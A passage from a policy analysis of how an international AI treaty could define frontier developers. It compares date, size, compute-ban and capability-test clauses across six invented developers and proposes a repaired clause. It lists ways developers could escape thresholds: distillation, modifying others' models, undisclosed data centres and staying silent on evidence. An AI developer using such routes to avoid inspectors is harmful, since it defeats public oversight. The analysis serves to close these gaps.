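The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, treats latecomers better and defines them with a numerical threshold. Under Article 5, a developing country qualified for special treatment if it consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year of the main controlled chemicals, weighted by how much they damage ozone. It could then delay compliance by ten years to meet its basic domestic needs, as long as its consumption did not exceed 0.3 kilograms per person in the meantime.

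The delay let developing countries use the refrigerators and air conditioners that richer countries had enjoyed for decades, but they still had to stop using CFCs by 2010. Richer countries had brought their own deadline forward to 1996, so the gap grew to 14 years.

China and India did not sign the original Montreal Protocol in 1987. In 1990 members agreed to create a fund, paid for by the richer countries, to cover the extra costs of complying, such as re-equipping a refrigerator factory. Developing and developed countries have the same number of seats on the committee that runs it. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. But replacing the chemicals was fairly cheap, and a fund could not so easily compensate a country for giving up a technology that may determine its economic and military future.

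Article 5 also lets a developing country notify the other members if it cannot comply because the money or technology has not arrived. They may not start proceedings against it until they have met to consider the problem, so richer countries that fail to pay lose some of their power to enforce the rules. The nuclear bargain had no such provision, and Burma's delegate would probably have welcomed a similar one for disarmament.

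Copying the per-person test for AI training would be a mistake, because the danger from a training run depends on its total size, not on how many people share it. If each country could have 100 advanced chips per million people, Singapore would get about 600, while India would get around 145,000, enough to perform 10²⁵ FLOP in two days. A ten-year delay would also be a mistake, because ozone damage builds up gradually from millions of small sources, whereas a single dangerous model could do enormous harm.

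The test would make more sense for deciding who pays into a fund and who draws on it. Likewise, a new member could have two or three extra years to set up a regulator or begin paying for inspections, but the limit on dangerous training would have to apply from the first day.

### What an AI agreement could offer

*Chips* are the most obvious benefit. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would reserve the most advanced ones for states with certified regulation, though if a state failed certification, members could reassess it once it complied. He admits that critics could call this an unfair divide, like the one between states with and without nuclear weapons, and thinks large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent it. He replies that export controls already divide the world, and that his scheme would at least give China a way to have them loosened.

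New chips outperform old ones so quickly that members would have to keep buying them. That helps with enforcement, because a member that cheated and lost access to new chips would soon fall behind. It also makes members dependent on the few allied countries that control the supply chain. A government considering whether to join would want its compliance judged by a body that those countries don't dominate.

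*Access to existing models* would let members benefit from systems that they are not allowed to build. In most cases, members would have to use the models through the developer's servers, since nobody can take back a copy of the weights. But the supplier could then cut off their access. After the US directive of June 2026 against foreign users of Mythos and Fable, few governments would rely on promised access to run their hospitals or tax offices unless it had some protection, such as servers on neutral territory under joint control.

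A charge on what companies earn from exempt models could finance a fund for national regulators, computing time for universities and defences against AI-enabled attacks. If a company earned $50 billion a year from a model that nobody else may match, a 2% charge would raise $1 billion. The charge would also make the exemption a little less valuable, and so less worth lobbying to keep.

An *exempt multinational project* goes further by giving the privilege to a joint institution instead of the leaders. Belfield sketches a partnership between the United States, its allies and their companies, and thinks it could be safer and more legitimate than projects run by large technology companies or a single state. The partnership would gradually absorb the remaining projects, and agreements with adversaries would come last.

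To the Chinese government, the project would look much like an American monopoly, even with other countries as members. Excluded states would probably also notice that its staff, methods and first models came from the companies that were already ahead. The project would be easier to accept if any country could join on published terms, if all members got access to new models at the same time, and if no single country could take the weights for itself. Even then, the project would be a single laboratory, with no competitor in a position to find its mistakes.

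*A route to a new status* has the fewest drawbacks. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lacks one, so only states that had tested a nuclear device before 1967 can count as nuclear-weapon states under it. An AI agreement could let a restricted developer apply for permission after, say, a year of clean inspections, if it met a published standard for guarding its weights and passed the same safety tests as the leaders. The regulator should have to decide within six months and give reasons. Privileged developers and their home governments should not have a veto, and the developers should have to requalify on the same terms every few years. A leader that stopped meeting the standard would then lose its status, which cannot happen when a fixed date decides who qualifies.

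### The case for having few frontier developers

All of this assumes that more competition at the frontier is good, and some people who worry about catastrophe disagree. With each additional frontier developer, spies have another place to steal a model from, and there is another team that could carelessly lose control of one. Inspectors also have another company to watch, and one more party has to agree before anyone slows down. In the earlier calculation, which used a risk of 1% per company per month, going from three companies to six raised the chance of at least one catastrophe over 18 months from 42% to 66%.

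Belfield's approach depends on there being only five to ten companies to regulate. *Aims, Limitations and Achievements* similarly assumes that a world where most countries had nuclear weapons would be less secure than one where only a few do. It also mentions the best-known dissenter, Kenneth Waltz, who argued that nuclear weapons make their owners more careful. Waltz's argument applies poorly to AI, because a company that fears its rivals' models may build its own faster.

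On this view, some entrenchment is acceptable because it keeps the number of companies down. The calculation is persuasive if each newcomer is as dangerous as the companies already there. It is less persuasive if newcomers push out careless incumbents, or if a protected company grows careless because nobody can replace it. It also leaves out other risks, such as the risk that two or three companies controlling the most capable AI in the world become too powerful for any government to regulate.

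An agreement could keep the number of frontier developers small while changing which companies they are. For example, it could allow five frontier licences and reassign them every three years according to safety record, so that an applicant with a better record could replace the weakest holder. Reassignment would disrupt research, and a company about to lose its licence might take risks to get the most out of its last months. Inspectors would have to watch the company especially closely during that period, and the agreement would need rules for the models it leaves behind.

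## Four draft definitions applied to six developers

A definition can sound fair in general and still treat a particular newcomer badly, or miss it altogether. The easiest way to find out is to try it on some examples. Suppose an agreement takes effect on January 1, 2027, and its negotiators are choosing among four clauses:

1. The *date clause*: only a developer that released a frontier model before July 1, 2026 may go on training general-purpose models.
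2. The *size clause*: a developer has duties if it trains a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and also has over $500 million a year in AI revenue or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research.
3. The *compute ban*: nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone planning to use more than 10²² FLOP needs approval from inspectors.
4. The *ability test*: a developer has duties for any model that can break into an agreed test network without human help.

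The date clause copies the nuclear treaty's cutoff, the size clause is Anthropic's test, and the ban uses the thresholds of Scher and colleagues. The ability test resembles the US government's hacking test, but with binding duties. The six developers are invented:

| Developer | Compute for its latest model | Money | Other facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, an established company | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | $40 billion revenue | Released its first frontier model in 2024 |
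| B, a new company | 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | No revenue, $3 billion a year on research | Has released nothing yet |
| C, which publishes its weights | 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | $200 million revenue, $100 million a year on research | Trained its model partly on the outputs of A's; nearly as capable; released in March 2026 |
| D, a state laboratory | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Has released nothing |
| E, a university group | 2 × 10²³ FLOP | Research grants | Much less capable |
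| F, a software company | 3 × 10²³ FLOP, added to a published model that took 2 × 10²⁶ | $700 million AI revenue | Released its version in October 2026 |

Each of the six developers wants to train another model like its latest. Inspectors have run the hacking test on every model except D's. The models from A, B, C and F passed, and E's failed.

| Developer | Date clause | Size clause | Compute ban | Ability test |
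|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | May continue | Has duties | Must stop | Has duties |
| B | Must stop | Has duties | Must stop | Has duties |
| C | Depends on whether "nearly as capable" is frontier | No duties | Must stop | Has duties |
| D | Must stop | Unknown | Must stop if its runs exceed 10²⁴ FLOP, which inspectors can't tell | Unknown |
| E | Must stop | No duties | Needs approval | No duties |
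| F | Must stop | Has duties only if the original model's compute counts | Needs approval, or must stop if the original model's compute counts | Has duties |

The ability test seems to do best, but the comparison is biased in its favor because the example uses the same test to decide which models are dangerous. The test would miss a model that was bad at hacking but good at designing pathogens.

### Why the clauses disagree

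The date clause stops B and E, however strong the evidence that they are safe. It also lets A continue without any duties, although A's model passed the hacking test. The clause stops E partly because of a drafting mistake. If it said "frontier models" instead of "general-purpose models", E could continue with its small models, but B would still have to stop.

Under the compute ban, E needs approval for a run that would take 200 H100 chips about a month. Scher and colleagues' draft would bring American and Chinese inspectors to the university. The version on the If Anyone Builds It website is less strict, since 30 days without an answer counts as approval, though the agency can extend the deadline.

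The ban's effect on the other developers depends on its compute limit. At 10²⁵ FLOP, the next-strictest limit in *How to Catch a GPU*, it would stop A and B but not C. At 10²⁷ FLOP, A could repeat its latest run or even use twice as much compute. But one of the two proposals with that limit also caps processing speed at 10¹⁹ operations per second, and at that speed A's latest run would take at least 19 months.

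B has duties under the size clause only because of the word "or". The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, shows how easily a drafter can leave out a developer like B. According to the blog post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an earlier draft used only revenue thresholds, so a rich laboratory that sold nothing would have had no duties. The bill as introduced requires anyone who trains a model above 10²⁶ operations to publish basic information and report incidents. But according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, the next tier requires both revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in development spending. B would therefore have the basic duties but would not need an annual audit, however much it spent.

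#### C, the developer that learned from a stronger model

C meets neither condition of the size clause. Its compute is 20% below the threshold, and neither its revenue nor its research spending is close to the level required. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), by Anthony Aguirre, would add the training compute of the stronger model, which would raise C's total to just over 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. C would then meet the compute condition, but its revenue and research spending would still be too low for it to have duties.

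The version of *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* that legislators passed before amending the law covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's own compute cost more than $5 million. At $2 per chip-hour, C's training cost about $11 million, so its model would be covered if partial distillation counts. C could argue that it doesn't, or deny having used A's outputs at all. Anthropic wants developers to report distillation attacks on their models to the government and to each other, and such a report from A might be the best available evidence.

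C matters more than its revenue suggests because it publishes its weights. If its model can break into a company network, anyone who downloads the model can use it to do that.

#### F, the developer that modified someone else's model

F's status depends on whether the original model's compute counts. If it does, F's total is about 200 times the ban. If it doesn't, F needs only an inspector's approval. Some drafters avoid both extremes by setting a separate limit for modifications, but their limits are very far apart:

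| Rule | Limit for modifying F's original model | F's compute as a share of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²³ FLOP | 300% |
| EU guidelines | 6.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a third of the original | 0.45% |
| California's vetoed SB 1047, as the California Assembly describes it | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1% |

If F crosses the limit, Scher and colleagues would forbid the run, while the other two rules would only impose duties on F. This difference explains some of the gap, but hardly a factor of several hundred.

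#### D, the state laboratory

The date clause plainly applies to D because D has never released a model, and the ban applies to everyone. Inspectors may not know whether D complies with either rule, but D can't dispute that both apply to it. Under the size clause and the ability test, D can dispute whether it has any duties, and it holds all the evidence.

Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably find data centres as small as about 10,000 H100s, but are unsure about sites with 1,000. With 10,000 H100s, D could break the 10²⁴ ban in three days but would need about four years to match A's training run. D could therefore break a strict limit at an undetected site, but it would struggle to catch up with A in secret.

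### The same models in 2030

Now suppose that three years have passed and that the compute needed for a given ability has fallen threefold each year, or 27-fold in total. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* found a similar rate, with the compute needed for a given performance halving about every eight months (95% interval of five to 14 months). Over three years, that interval implies a fall of between sixfold and almost 150-fold.

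The table shows what would happen to new developers that built models only as good as those of 2026, if they were otherwise the same size as the originals:

| A model as capable as | Compute needed in 2030 | Size clause | Compute ban | Ability test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's | 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Has duties | Must stop | Has duties |
| B's | 7.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | No duties | Must stop | Has duties |
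| C's | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | No duties | Needs approval | Has duties |
| E's | 7.4 × 10²¹ FLOP | No duties | Free to train | No duties |
| F's, counting only the added training | 1.1 × 10²² FLOP | No duties | Needs approval | Has duties |

The size clause no longer covers B's successor, which is as dangerous as B was and spends as much. A would probably keep using enormous amounts of compute and retain its duties, but the clause stops covering companies that reach A's old level a few years later.

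The ban would no longer cover C's successor, which could go ahead with an inspector's approval. But Scher and colleagues' draft should also slow the fall in the compute needed for a given capability by restricting research on better algorithms. It also lets a technical body lower the thresholds, so the ban would become outdated only if nobody updated them.

A faster fall would be much worse for both clauses. A February 2026 essay in Epoch AI's newsletter gives its writer's personal best guess as tenfold a year. At that rate, the fall would be 1,000-fold over three years, and a model like A's would take only 5 × 10²³ FLOP. The size clause would exempt it. The ban would allow it with approval, and would allow a model like C's without approval.

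D would also be harder to monitor. At the threefold rate, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s could match A's 2026 model in under two months instead of four years, and newer chips would shorten that time further.

The ability test would still classify a given model the same way in 2030, but it would cover far more developers. If Epoch AI's capabilities index keeps rising by 14 points a year, the frontier will be 42 points higher, about twice the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Even E might be covered. Its 2 × 10²³ FLOP would achieve as much as 5.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP does today, which is two-thirds of what C used, and E could learn from a stronger model as C did. If a model that can break into networks is still dangerous in 2030, E should have duties, but a university can't afford duties designed for A.

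The date clause doesn't depend on compute, so better algorithms can't loosen it. It would still favor A in 2030, even if A had become careless or fallen far behind, and it would have kept B out for three years.

### Repairing the size clause

The date clause is the worst of the four, but there is little point in repairing it because it contains nothing except the date. Of the other three, the size clause holds up worst over time, but its basic idea is better than the date clause's, and three changes would improve it.

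*The first change is to add ability as an alternative to compute.* A model would count if it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train or passed the hacking test. This brings in F now and B's successor in 2030. Anthropic suggests that a capability threshold may make sense as dangerous models get cheaper to train. According to *Thoughts on SB 1047*, an early version of that bill also covered a model below the compute threshold if its developer expected it to perform as well as a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP could in 2024. The European Commission can designate individual models for the same purpose, and a panel of scientists can alert it to candidates.

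C still escapes after this change, because the clause also requires revenue or spending that C doesn't have.

*Second, size should determine only who has the expensive duties.* Every developer of a dangerous model would have to report incidents and let inspectors test its safeguards, but only the large ones would pay for yearly audits. This would finally cover C without imposing A's costs on it. For the spending test, drafters could borrow from *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House, 2026), which counts money spent on AI development however the company's accountants classify it. The test should also count chips that a partner or a ministry provides free.

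*Third, an agreement should require developers to take the test and specify what happens if they refuse.* Otherwise C could avoid its duties by never checking what its model can do, and D could avoid them by staying silent. Scher and colleagues' draft presumes that unauthorised AI development that breaks its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. A milder presumption would give any developer that withholds the evidence the same duties as A. It wouldn't reveal a hidden data centre, but D's government would gain nothing by staying silent about a known one.

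The repaired clause might read:

> A developer has basic duties for any model that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train or that passes the agreed test. A developer that uses more than 10²³ FLOP to train a model, or to modify someone else's, must submit the result for testing. A developer with more than $500 million a year in AI revenue, or more than $1 billion a year in AI spending, must also pay for yearly audits. A developer that withholds the evidence needed to apply this clause has all of these duties.

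A, B and F would have all the duties, and so would D unless it opened its records. C would have only the basic duties. E would have to submit its model for one test and could then proceed with its research.

The weak point is now the 10²³ FLOP threshold, which determines who has to take the test. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a model like C's would drop below the threshold in just under four years, or in under two if it falls tenfold a year. At the slower rate, a modification like F's would reach the threshold after one year. Setting the threshold at 10²² FLOP instead would extend that to three years, but many more harmless models would have to be tested.

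Somebody therefore has to keep revising the figure. Anthropic wants a government agency to review its criteria at least once a year, and Bullock, Arnold and Bernardo, in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, want a capable body to regularly update which models a policy covers. The reviewers need the power to lower the figure. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* asks for this change to the FRONTIER Act, whose adjustment mechanism is geared towards raising it. The agreement would also need tests for other dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

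### A checklist for reading a draft definition

Even the repaired clause treats a model at 9 × 10²² FLOP differently from one at 1.1 × 10²³. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that most risks vary continuously while thresholds divide developers sharply, so every definition will produce some odd results. These questions should bring out the worst ones:

1. Does meeting the definition give a developer duties or a privilege? If it is a privilege, can a newcomer like B ever earn it?
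2. What happens to a company with no revenue, and to a laboratory with no published budget? Reread every "and" and "or" with these two in mind.
3. Whose compute counts? The draft should have an answer for a modified model, for a model trained on another model's outputs, and for the compute that produced the training data.
4. How could a developer get the same ability and stay below the line? *Beyond Training* lists four ways: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging a model, and spending more compute when the model answers.
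5. Who is the developer if several organisations train a model together? Under the EU's guidelines it is usually the coordinator, as Freshfields explains, but it can be the consortium itself.
6. Do exemptions depend on what an organisation is or on what it is doing? New York exempts accredited colleges only to the extent that they do academic research, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). A blanket exemption would let a company move its training to a friendly university.
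7. Who has to prove what when records are missing or a government refuses entry?
8. Would the clause still cover today's most dangerous models if they took a 27th of the compute to train? What about a thousandth?
9. Who can change the numbers, how quickly, and in which direction?
10. Which real developers would the clause affect on the first day, and what would each have to stop doing? If the drafters can't produce this list, they don't yet know what they have written.
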